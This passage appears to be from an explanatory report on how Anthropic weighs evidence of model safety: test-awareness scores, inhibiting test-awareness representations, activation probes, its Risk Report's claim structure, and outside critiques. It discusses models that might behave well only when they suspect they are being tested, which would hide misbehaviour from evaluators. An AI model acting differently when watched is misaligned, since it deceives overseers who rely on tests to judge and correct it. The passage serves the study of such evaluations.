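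This score mainly affects how far one can trust the other tests. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts. If awareness had suppressed misbehaviour in all of the 43% of transcripts it affected, the rate without it could be as high as 44%. If awareness had suppressed none, the rate would be no higher than 1%. The 43% figure is consistent with both cases.

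Intervening on a model's internal representations could help show whether its behaviour in a test is representative. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments that inhibited representations of test awareness and examined the effect in scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. If misbehaviour rises after such an intervention but not after a random one of the same size, the original test probably underestimated how often the model misbehaves.

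Internal evidence is one part among many of the overall case for safety. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting the model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. It rests on four supporting claims about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the models, and the results of the alignment assessment. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the alignment assessment includes activation readings alongside many behavioural tests.

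Anthropic considered the assessment of Mythos 5.1 somewhat weaker evidence than that of Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. This did not significantly change its confidence in the main claims, because several other claims supported each one. But multiple supporting claims, like multiple probes, add confidence only to the extent that they are independent. For example, if a model behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested, both the alignment assessment and the record of earlier models could be misleading.

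In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. It based this change, the main one in its risk rating, on disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations rather than on an internal score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for the newer model but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression, without saying in advance which results would change its mind.

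Anthropic does not treat a probe score, or any other reading of activations, as sufficient evidence that a model is safe. Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute do not consider current lie detectors sufficient either. Anthropic's documents do not establish what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or regulators would accept.
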